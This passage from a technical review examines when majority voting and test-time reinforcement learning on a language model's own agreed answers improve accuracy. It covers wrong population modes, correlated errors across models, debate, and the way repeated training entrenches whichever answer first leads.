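Tests on other model families give conflicting results. Shao and colleagues ran TTRL on ten models and found that it consistently helped Qwen models but often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. However, Zuo and colleagues report that it raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.9 to 61.6 percent on MATH-500, and Wang and colleagues report a similar rise, from 40.3 to 57.4 percent. Because Llama shows little sign of having memorised the benchmark and gained little from random rewards, these results are better evidence that the majority vote itself helps than the larger gains on Qwen2.5-Math. Differences in prompts and training settings may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly.

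Results on AIME 2025 also suggest that TTRL can do more than recover memorised answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 6.1 to 17.4 percent and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct's from 8.0 to 15.2 percent. Two of the other three models broke down during training, and the third barely improved. The experiments had no random-reward runs, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the votes.

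Researchers still disagree about why spurious rewards work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, lists clipping, memorised problems and the model's existing strength as competing explanations and considers the question open. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that memorisation cannot fully explain the effect, because the problems it trains on do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's predictions are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favours memorisation and traces it to particular layers of the model. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes the memorisation it sets out to explain.

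The choice of training problems also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the prompts were mathematical. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model hardly improved on MATH and got worse on AMC. A fair control for TTRL would therefore use random rewards with the same prompts, model and settings. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families.

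### Training on the whole agreed solution

CANON, proposed by Gkountouras and colleagues, includes a control of this kind and uses more of the agreed solution than its final answer. It samples 32 solutions per problem and, from those with the majority answer, selects the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A frozen copy of the model is given this solution and calculates next-token probabilities at every position in all 32 rollouts. The model in training is given only the problem and learns to match these probabilities, so it gets guidance on every token instead of a single reward for the whole rollout. On AMC, this raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 66.0 to 76.5 percent in 1.2 hours of GPU time, while TTRL reached 70.3 percent in 8.1 hours. Most of the gain came from the solution itself, since accuracy was only 66.6 percent when a placeholder without content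 replaced it and 69.9 percent with an agreed solution to a different problem. Over 1,493 results from three models, accuracy rose by 21.5 points on problems where the majority answer was correct but had less than half the votes. It fell by 3.0 points in the 41 cases where a wrong answer had at least half.

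## When the most common answer is wrong

Whether a majority answer is correct depends on how the policy divides its probability among the possible answers.

### The mode condition

For a given prompt, let $P(a)$ be the total probability of all rollouts that end in answer $a$. If the policy produces $m$ independent rollouts, the vote share of each answer approaches $P(a)$ as $m$ grows. With enough rollouts, the majority answer is therefore almost certain to be the population mode, the answer with the highest $P(a)$. Write $a^*$ for the correct answer and $\beta$ for the probability of the most popular wrong one. A large vote then picks the correct answer exactly when

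$$P(a^*)>\beta,\qquad \beta=\max_{a\neq a^*}P(a).$$

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) derives the condition in this form. The condition compares the correct answer with each wrong answer separately, so a correct answer can win with much less than half the probability.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed the two-answer case, using a jury whose members vote independently and are each right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, a larger jury (with an odd number of members, to avoid ties) is more often right, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent. If it is below one half, a larger jury is more often wrong. The table gives the chance that the majority is wrong with two possible answers.

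| Votes | Each vote right with probability 0.6 | Each vote right with probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 9 | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 65 | 5.1% | 94.9% |

People often doubt the theorem because real jurors are not independent, since they hear the same witnesses and read the same newspapers. Rollouts are closer to independent, because a program can draw each one separately from the same policy with the same prompt. For rollouts, the more doubtful assumption is that each vote is more likely to be right than wrong, which has to hold on every question and not just on average.

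Suppose a model answers 60 percent of two-option questions correctly. If it has a 60 percent chance on each question, a majority vote over enough rollouts gets nearly all of them right. If it always answers the same 60 percent correctly and always misses the rest, voting changes nothing. In both cases, the rollouts are independent and their average accuracy is 60 percent.

With more than two answers, a correct share of 0.4 can win or lose, depending on where the other 0.6 goes:

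| How the wrong answers divide 0.6 | Population mode | Chance that 65 votes pick a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with 0.6 | wrong | 95% |
| One with 0.45, three with 0.05 each | wrong | about two thirds |
| Six with 0.1 each | correct | under 1% |

Self-consistency relies on mistakes scattering, as they do in the last row. In the middle row, the correct answer still wins a 65-rollout vote about a third of the time, because its probability of 0.40 is close to the leading wrong answer's 0.45. It would win less often with more rollouts.

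### Two sources of majority error

Wang and colleagues, who introduced PC-Dr.DPO, separate these two ways for a vote to go wrong. *Population-majority bias* means that the population mode itself is wrong. *Finite-rollout variation* means that the sampled majority differs from the mode by chance. For a prompt $x$, let $B(x)$ be 1 if the mode is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V_m(x)$ be the probability that the majority of $m$ rollouts differs from the mode. With two possible answers, the probability $U_m(x)$ that the majority is wrong is

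$$U_m(x)=B(x)+\big(1-2B(x)\big)V_m(x).$$

The probability that the majority is wrong reduces to $V_m$ when the mode is right and $1-V_m$ when the mode is wrong. Chance variation accounts for all the errors in the first case and all the correct answers in the second. With nine votes, $V_9$ is 0.267 whether the correct share is 0.6 or 0.4, so the majority is wrong 26.7 percent of the time at 0.6 and 73.3 percent at 0.4, as in the table above.

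The formula is exact only when there are two possible answers. If there are more, a sample that misses a wrong mode may land on another wrong answer, so chance variation leads to the correct answer on fewer questions.

In a set of prompts, let $\alpha$ be the fraction whose most common answer is wrong. Suppose the share of correct rollouts on every prompt is at least $\gamma$ away from one half. Wang and colleagues prove that the average error of a majority vote over $m$ rollouts differs from $\alpha$ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. With more rollouts, the error therefore approaches $\alpha$ rather than zero.

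Take a set in which 70 percent of the questions have a correct share of 0.6 and the other 30 percent have 0.4. The most common answer is wrong 46.0 percent of the time with one vote, 40.7 percent with nine and 32.0 percent with 65. No number of votes brings this below 30 percent. Between one vote and 65, the error on the harder questions rises from 60 to 95 percent, even though the overall error falls. The guarantee is loose at this scale. With $\gamma=0.1$ and 65 votes, it allows the overall error to be 27 points from the 30 percent limit, although the true difference is 2.

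The same $\alpha$ limits what Wang and colleagues can guarantee about a model trained with DPO on these votes. Their upper bound on its true loss is the sum of its training loss, $\alpha$, the term $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$ and a term that shrinks as the number of preference pairs grows. Adding rollouts or pairs doesn't reduce $\alpha$, so no guarantee of this kind can fall below the share of prompts whose most common answer is wrong. Training may still do less damage than the bound allows, and the model may learn something useful from other prompts.

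Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per prompt. With more rollouts, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fluctuated less and the model improved more steadily. This fluctuation is the part of the error that extra sampling can reduce, and the only part that PC-Dr.DPO addresses.

### Why votes alone cannot reveal a wrong mode

A policy might produce 10,000 rollouts for one problem, with 6,000 ending in 12 and 4,000 in 15. The policy and the prompt determine these proportions, regardless of the true answer. The votes would be the same whether 12 or 15 were correct, and so would any quantity calculated from them, such as the vote share, margin or entropy. A program therefore can't use these quantities to determine which answer is correct.

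Khanbayov and Kurban prove a stronger version for whole sets of questions. Agreement can approach 100 percent on every question while nearly all the majority answers are wrong. ScPO's high correlation between votes and accuracy shows that its models and datasets were far from this extreme, but Prasad and colleagues needed gold answers to measure that correlation.

Checking the majority answer against labels on a hundred randomly chosen problems gives an estimate of $\alpha$ for the whole set, but it does not show which of the remaining majorities are wrong.

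Logical relations between questions can also expose some errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) have two models judge pairs of opposite claims, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, and detecting this doesn't require knowing which claim is true. Suppose that both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and that in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The check finds those 6 errors. It misses the other 4, where the models reject the true claim, because accepting one claim and rejecting its opposite is logically consistent.

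Across 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, the check caught 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. These figures are corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The check misses consistent mistakes and works only for questions that come in such pairs.

### Question difficulty and wrong consensus on GPQA

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the mode is wrong in practice and whether a wrong consensus needs any special explanation. It uses GPT-4.1 samples that Ding had published, in which each run consists of 50 answers to one question. The simplest explanation for a wrong majority is that the question is hard for the model, so correct answers are rare and some wrong answer is the most common.

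To test this, they simulated independent votes, each with a chance of being correct equal to the model's real accuracy on that question. They spread the incorrect votes evenly across the wrong options. As a control, they repeated the simulation using the model's average accuracy for every question. The table gives the percentage of runs on GPQA, the four-option science test, in which a wrong answer won.

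| Model | Real votes | Simulated, each question's accuracy | Simulated, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.0 | 46.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.4 | 34.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 41.9 | 29.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 59.8 | 46.4 | 8.8 |

Difficulty alone produced 70 to 89 percent as many wrong majorities as the real votes did. The mode condition explains why the control failed badly. GPT-4.1 answered correctly 47 percent of the time on average, which leaves about 18 percent for each wrong option if the errors spread evenly. With those probabilities, a vote of 50 almost never picks a wrong answer. But the real model's accuracy was far from average on most questions, and its wrong majorities came from questions where its accuracy was very low.

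"Difficulty" here means how often the model itself was right, so the result shows where wrong majorities occur but doesn't explain why those questions are hard. It also leaves a gap of 6 to 14 points on GPQA. Real wrong votes favour particular options, so a wrong answer can win even when the correct one is fairly common.

#### How strongly wrong answers agree

Difficulty explains much less about how large the wrong majorities were. GPT-4.1's wrong majority answers on GPQA received about 87 percent of the votes on average. If the errors had been evenly spread, those answers would have received just under 40 percent.

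Zhang and colleagues then simulated votes using each question's own pattern of errors, estimated from other runs of the same question. If most of the wrong answers in the other runs were option C, most of the simulated errors were too. This reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the observed agreement across the four GPQA rows, while evenly spread errors reproduced only 43 to 55 percent. Most of the agreement on wrong answers thus comes from errors on each question concentrating on a particular option. The analysis cannot show why they do, but common patterns in the training data are one possibility.

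Because of such agreement, even a unanimous answer is weak evidence of correctness. In the GPQA runs where all 50 of GPT-4.1's answers matched, the shared answer was right 59 percent of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini the figure was 74 percent, or 83 percent with step-by-step reasoning. Voting can also be worse than taking one answer. On the GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 nano found hardest, about 13 percent of its single answers were right, and the majority answer was right 9 percentage points less often than a single answer. The right-hand column of the Condorcet table shows this effect. The overall average hides it because voting helps on easier questions.

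#### Independent rollouts and changing prompts

On AIME, where the answers are not limited to four options, the same simulation reproduced only 59 to 78 percent of the agreement in wrong GPT-4.1 runs. The shortfall could reflect some dependence among the votes beyond a fixed set of favourites, but it could also come from differences between prompts. The samples came from 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts. If the favourite wrong answer varied from one prompt to another, other people's runs would be a poor guide to it.

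Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test on five open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. They used a single protocol, with four runs of 32 votes per question. This time the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA and AIME, as expected if rollouts from one model and one prompt behave as independent draws. The comparison cannot show what was different about GPT-4.1, because both the models and the sampling method changed.

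The GPT-4.1 mini data also show that the mode can change with the sampling conditions. For 178 GPQA questions, Zhang and colleagues compared two runs of 50 answers. The most common answer differed in 40 percent of cases, and in 17 percent even when at least 98 percent of the answers in one of the runs had agreed. Chance alone would almost never reverse so large a majority. The two runs came from different batches, probably with different prompts, so the population mode seems to depend on the prompt as well as the model.

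### Redrawn charts with exact answers

Khanbayov and Kurban based an experiment on this kind of variation. They wrote a program that generates data, draws it as a chart and calculates the exact answer to a question about it, such as which bar is tallest. The program then redraws the same data in eight styles, changing things like the colours, fonts, image shape and plotting software. The correct answer stays the same, so any disagreement among a model's answers must come from the model.

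They tested three vision-language models, which take both images and text: Qwen2.5-VL with 7 and 3 billion parameters, and InternVL2 with 8 billion. Each model answered questions about 1,050 sets of drawings, covering seven kinds of chart. For numerical answers, they took the median instead of a vote and accepted errors of up to 5 percent.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen 7B | Qwen 3B | InternVL2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
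| One answer | 64.4 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Vote over eight answers to one drawing | 64.4 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Vote over eight drawings | 70.1 | 62.6 | 62.4 |

Sampling more answers to the same drawing hardly helped, presumably because a model that misreads a drawing tends to misread it the same way again. Voting over different drawings raised accuracy by about 6 points, since a misreading caused by one style may not recur in another. The choice of plotting software caused the most extra disagreement, more than twice as much as the next feature.

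Agreement across drawings was also a good guide to correctness. Between a question that a model answered correctly and one that it didn't, agreement was higher on the correct one 86 to 91 percent of the time. The models were right on 86 to 92 percent of questions where agreement was highest, and on almost none where it was lowest. This is a much better record than GPT-4.1's on GPQA, but about one in ten near-unanimous answers was still wrong.

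#### How the spread of errors sets a threshold

The mode condition suggests when agreement can prove that an answer is correct. Khanbayov and Kurban call a model's errors on a question *diffuse at level $L$* if the most popular wrong answer has at most $1/L$ of the total probability of all wrong answers:

$$\beta\le\frac{1-P(a^*)}{L}.$$

If the mode is wrong, its probability is $\beta$. Since $1-P(a^*)$ is at most 1, $\beta$ is at most $1/L$, so any answer with a probability above $1/L$ must be correct. This threshold is one half when errors are split evenly between two wrong answers ($L = 2$) and one third when they are split evenly among three ($L = 3$). When all errors fall on a single answer, $L$ is 1, and even unanimous agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

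ScPO usually keeps problems where the most common answer gets at least half the votes. A majority is a safe sign of correctness only where $L$ is at least 2.

Calculating $L$ requires knowing the correct answer, so Khanbayov and Kurban propose measuring it on generated charts and applying the resulting threshold to unlabelled questions elsewhere. On the non-numerical questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was 1.33 for the two Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2, corresponding to thresholds of 75 and 67 percent.

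In 27 to 31 percent of the same cases, every wrong answer was identical, so $L$ was 1. A threshold that is valid for all questions has to allow for the smallest $L$, which no threshold can do here. A threshold of 75 percent would filter out many wrong majorities, but the majorities that pass could still be wrong. Using it on another kind of question also assumes that errors spread there as they do on the charts.

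Small samples create a further problem. The rule concerns the policy's true probabilities, but the winning answer's vote share tends to overstate its probability because an answer wins partly by luck. If four answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the winner's expected share is 0.67 with two votes and 0.54 with eight.

#### Training on the agreed answers

Khanbayov and Kurban then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers. They trained it on 250 sets of drawings covering five kinds of chart, and held back 100 sets of pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. They ran this experiment five times, with three random seeds on one generated dataset and one seed on each of two others. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

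| Run | Trained charts, one answer | Trained charts, vote | Held-back charts, one answer | Held-back charts, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, seed 1 | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Dataset 1, seed 2 | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Dataset 1, seed 3 | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Dataset 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Dataset 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

Voting accuracy fell in all five runs on both the trained and the held-back charts. Single-answer accuracy rose slightly in two runs on the trained charts but fell in all five on the held-back charts. The model's answers on the held-back charts still became more consistent after training in every run.

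Khanbayov and Kurban explain this with the mode condition. Training on the majority answer makes the mode more probable, but nothing in the objective moves it towards the correct answer. Training also tends to make the errors less diffuse, which makes agreement less informative. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and three wrong ones have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Then $L$ is 2, and a share above one half would prove an answer correct. If training moves the whole 0.3 to the leading wrong answer, $L$ drops to 1.14 and the threshold rises to 0.875. Consistent with this, agreement became a poorer guide to correctness on the trained charts in every run.

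The results on scatter plots partly fit the explanation. The model's accuracy on them was only 20 to 32 percent before training, so many of its pseudo-labels were wrong. After training, accuracy fell to between 0 and 6 percent on two of the datasets, but stayed about the same on the third with all three seeds.

The explanation is less convincing for the held-back charts, where the losses were largest, because the model never trained on wrong answers to those questions. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can damage a model's other abilities whatever the labels are. Khanbayov and Kurban report no run with the true answers as labels, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from wrong majorities and how much from fine-tuning itself. They also used only one model and one training setup.

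#### The gains that Kaya and colleagues reported

The results contradict an earlier success with a similar idea. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, alter a question's image and wording in ways meant to preserve its meaning. They average the model's next-token probabilities over eight altered versions to produce one answer. They also fine-tune the model on that answer as a pseudo-label. They report improvements with both methods on nine benchmarks, which include photographs, diagrams and text in images.

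In their detailed figures for SmolVLM2, a model with 2.2 billion parameters, averaging without any fine-tuning raised mean accuracy from 43.8 to 47.9 percent. Almost half of that gain came from two benchmarks on which the original model scored zero, which suggests that it had been giving answers in the wrong format. On ChartQA, a chart-reading test, accuracy rose only from 74.2 to 75.6 percent.

Khanbayov and Kurban note that the two studies use different models, benchmarks and image changes, and that Kaya and colleagues combine token probabilities, while their own method combines final answers. They present their result as a case in which the objective fails, not as a refutation. Another difference, which may matter at least as much, is that Kaya and colleagues reset the model to its original weights before each new question, so a wrong pseudo-label can affect only the answer to that question.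 Khanbayov and Kurban trained one model on all 250 examples before testing it. Most of the methods in the earlier sections, including ScPO and TTRL, also keep their updates.

### Votes from different models

Combining rollouts from several models helps to the extent that their most common wrong answers differ. When each model contributes the same number of rollouts, the mode condition applies to the average of their probabilities. Suppose two models each give the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer 0.6, so that each model's mode is wrong. If their wrong answers differ, the average is 0.4 for the correct answer and 0.3 for each wrong one, so the combined vote favours the correct answer. If their wrong answers are the same, the averages are still 0.4 and 0.6, and the combined vote favours the wrong answer.

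#### Shared mistakes

Different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

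Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. But more accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for those factors, so replacing a single model's vote with a panel of the best available models may help less than hoped. Part of the agreement may only mean that some wrong options would tempt anyone, since the random baseline treats all wrong options as equally attractive, but shared mistakes affect a vote the same way whatever their cause.

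In the benchmark study *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a majority vote cannot identify which one. Correlated mistakes are not the only reason the vote did worse than the best model, because some of the gap must come from counting weak and strong models equally.

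*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, their combined vote carries about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine models that judged about 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, though independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

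#### Diversity and accuracy

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but may do little about the shared errors themselves. Gorbett and colleagues show why with a formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and $\rho$ the correlation between those errors. The probability that both accept it is

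$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If both models accept 20 percent of false claims and $\rho$ is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, while keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent. A less similar second model is therefore a poor choice if it is also less accurate.

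Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent even though the correlation again fell. These experiments tested pairs of models judging fixed claims, so they do not directly measure votes on mathematics problems with open-ended answers.

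The answer format also matters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measures how often 67 models all fail on the same question. No voting or selection rule can get such a question right, because none of the candidate answers is correct. These joint failures almost never happened on multiple-choice GPQA. With only four options and dozens of models, some model is likely to pick the right one, if only by luck. Joint failures did happen on the same questions without the options, and on open-ended mathematics and programming. The correlations between pairs of models understated the rate of joint failure by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3, so a panel that looks fairly diverse when its models are compared two at a time can still fail together on some questions.

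#### Agreement after a debate

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) analyse debates in which models read one another's responses and answer again, like those Samanta and colleagues used to build preference pairs. They assume that a model first infers an underlying idea from the question and the responses, then writes its answer from that idea alone. Under this assumption, they prove that as the number of identical models grows, the chance that another round changes the most likely idea approaches zero. If enough responses express the same idea, they outweigh both the other responses and the question. When some of the models share a misconception, each additional model that holds it lowers the debate's expected accuracy.

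Estornell and Liu add that more models are unlikely to fix such a misconception if it comes from shared training data. But debate can also spread good arguments, and the theorems describe limits for large groups, while Samanta and colleagues got their gains with just three copies of a model.

Debate between models removes the disagreement that would otherwise mark an answer as doubtful. In the experiments in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate eliminated almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. A verification step corrected some errors when applied before the debate, but none when applied afterwards. After such a debate, a vote threshold would accept those wrong answers, and a margin weight would give them full weight.

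## How repeated training strengthens the first majority

Training a model on the result of a vote makes the majority answer more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote. If the majority is wrong, repeated training can reinforce the error. Voting without training leaves the model unchanged, so a wrong majority produces only one wrong answer.

### One problem, several updates

He and colleagues calculate how far one update can move the policy. They start from the objective that DPO and GRPO share and use TTRL's reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. The reference model is the policy at the start of the current round, $\pi_k$, instead of a copy frozen before training. The exact solution given earlier for DPO then becomes

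$$\pi^*_{k+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\times\begin{cases}e^{1/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ ends in the majority answer,}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, not the probability of a wrong answer as in the previous section, and $Z_k(x)$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Let $p_k$ be the total probability of all responses that end in the majority answer. Adding up the two cases gives

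$$p^*_{k+1}=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p^*_{k+1}}{1-p^*_{k+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

A full update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real training step usually makes only part of this update, so the factor is best read as an upper limit.

Suppose $\beta=1$ and, on some problem, the policy answers 12 with probability 0.40 and 15 with probability 0.30, with the remaining 0.30 spread across many other answers. Each full update multiplies the odds of 12 by about 2.72. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by a common factor, so 15 keeps half of the probability not on 12.

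| Full updates | Odds of 12 | Probability of 12 | Probability of 15 | Chance that 15 appears among 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 79% |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 51% |
| 3 | 13.39 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 25% |

The three updates don't depend on the true answer. They raise the model's accuracy on this problem from 40 to 93 percent if 12 is correct, but lower it from 30 to 3 percent if 15 is correct. After the updates, three out of four groups of eight rollouts contain no solution ending in 15, so if 15 is correct, even a perfect checker would usually have no correct solution to reward.

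The growth from round to round depends on renewing the reference model. If the reference were frozen before training, a policy at 0.64 would already be the best for this reward, and further rounds wouldn't change it. In practice, the penalty in TTRL is too weak to restrain the policy. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, give its coefficient as 0.001. This puts the ceiling at $e^{1000}$, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how fast the majority answer becomes more likely.

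The same process can affect more than mathematical answers. Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding the majority answer can strengthen a model's existing behaviour, whether safe or harmful.

### The convergence theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about training without end. It makes two assumptions:

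1. The majority answer is the same in every round as in the first.
2. Every update raises the probability of that answer.

By the theorem, $p_k$ approaches 1 geometrically, with each round removing at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, and the probability of every other answer approaches 0. Solutions that end in the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the policy may still reach that answer through several different solutions.

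The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability can rise in every round and still level off at 0.7 if the steps shrink quickly enough. The proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the ideal policy. Near the end of training, each round multiplies the gap between the probability and 1 by at most about $1-\eta(1-e^{-1/\beta})$. The theorem's rate, $e^{-1/\beta}$, holds only when every update reaches the ideal policy. With $\beta=1$, ideal updates cut the gap to 37 percent of its size per round, while updates that cover a tenth of the distance cut it to 94 percent.

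The first assumption matters more because it rules out recovery. He and colleagues justify it by noting that a large enough vote always finds the most probable answer, and that training then makes this answer even more probable. The argument is weaker for small votes. In the example, 15 gets more votes than 12 in about 29 percent of groups of eight rollouts. A full update on such a vote would raise 15 from 0.30 to 0.54 and lower 12 to 0.26, putting 15 in the lead. Real updates are much smaller, so one lucky vote rarely decides the outcome, but several in a row early in training could if two answers are close.

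Hwang and Hwang reach a similar result without assuming a stable majority. They model training on one problem as a continuous process that follows the average update, and they reward each answer in proportion to its probability. They add a term that pulls the policy towards giving all $n$ possible answers equal probability. If the coefficient of this term is below $1/n$, almost every starting policy ends up favouring the answer that was most probable at the start. They also prove that no reward that treats all answers alike can change the order of the answers' probabilities in this model, so a wrong answer that starts as the most probable remains the most probable.

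### Experiments on single problems

To check their assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 updates each, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answers started with 7 to 15 percent of the rollouts. They had 80 to 91 percent by the 20th update and at least 98.5 percent by the 50th. The majority answer stayed the same throughout on all four problems. Votes of this size remove almost all sampling error, so the test supports the theorem under favourable conditions but leaves open how stable a vote of eight or 64 rollouts would be.

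He and colleagues also ran a larger experiment, on 25 MATH-500 problems, that did not use votes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately for 100 passes, with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was trajectory entropy, which here means the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own response. They then checked the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Its correctness changed on only 3 of the 25 problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in what it was already doing.

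On the two problems where the greedy answer changed from wrong to right, the response with the highest reward was usually correct. On the problem where the greedy answer changed from right to wrong, the highest-reward response kept alternating between correct and incorrect. Training thus moved the model toward whichever responses received the highest reward. This is indirect evidence about voting, because the reward measured confidence instead of agreement.

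### The influence of other problems

Most training runs update one set of weights on many problems, and an update for one problem also changes the answers to others. He et al. showed this with six further MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. After training on any one of them, the model correctly answered two unseen problems that it had previously gotten wrong. It had also learned to answer the same two problems in the 25-problem experiment, so a small update may have been enough to correct them.

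In ordinary batches, most of the change in a model's output on a prompt comes from the other prompts in the batch. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* measures the share that comes from the prompt's own part of the update. With 64 to 128 prompts per batch, that share was below 0.4 percent for two Qwen3 models, and with 64 prompts it was 0.83 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still raised the probability of a correct response on 82 percent of them.

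Training on votes for other problems can overturn a wrong majority. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, none of which it trained on. After 20 steps of training, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would have produced. Only 4.4 percent of the initially correct majorities became wrong.

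But this run drew new prompts at every step. TTRL makes up to 80 passes over the same small benchmark, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* warns that errors may accumulate when training returns to the same prompts. Even with new prompts, the errors of nine successive updates added up slightly faster than independent errors would. After 20 steps, training on voted labels had raised the accuracy of a 64-rollout vote on MATH-500 from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training on true labels had raised it to 84.5 percent.

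Shared weights can also make the problem worse. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 64 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, where the model responded with only the letter of its chosen option. The model mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions, which no theory that treats each problem separately would predict.

### Tracking problems through TTRL

The theorem predicts that a model improves on problems where the majority answer is correct and gets worse on the rest. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL to see what happens in practice. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with TTRL's usual numbers of rollouts but no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

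For each problem, they recorded the share of responses that matched the true answer. The average over the first three checkpoints is the initial accuracy, $I$, and the average over the last five is the final accuracy, $F$. Six categories describe the change:

| Category | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | $I\ge 0.7$ | $F\ge 0.6$ |
| Degraded | $I\ge 0.5$ | $F<I-0.2$ |
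| Learned | $I<0.15$ | $F\ge 0.5$ |
| Marginal degraded | $0.15\le I<0.7$ | $F<I-0.15$ |
| Marginal stable | $0.15\le I<0.7$ | $F\ge I-0.15$ |
| Always wrong | $I<0.15$ | $F<0.5$ |

Across AIME 2025 and MATH-500, the three models stayed right on 44.5 percent of problems, got worse on 21.6 percent and learned to solve 0.7 percent. Lin and colleagues conclude that TTRL's gains come mostly from sharpening answers the model could already give, and that problems made worse by training outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1.

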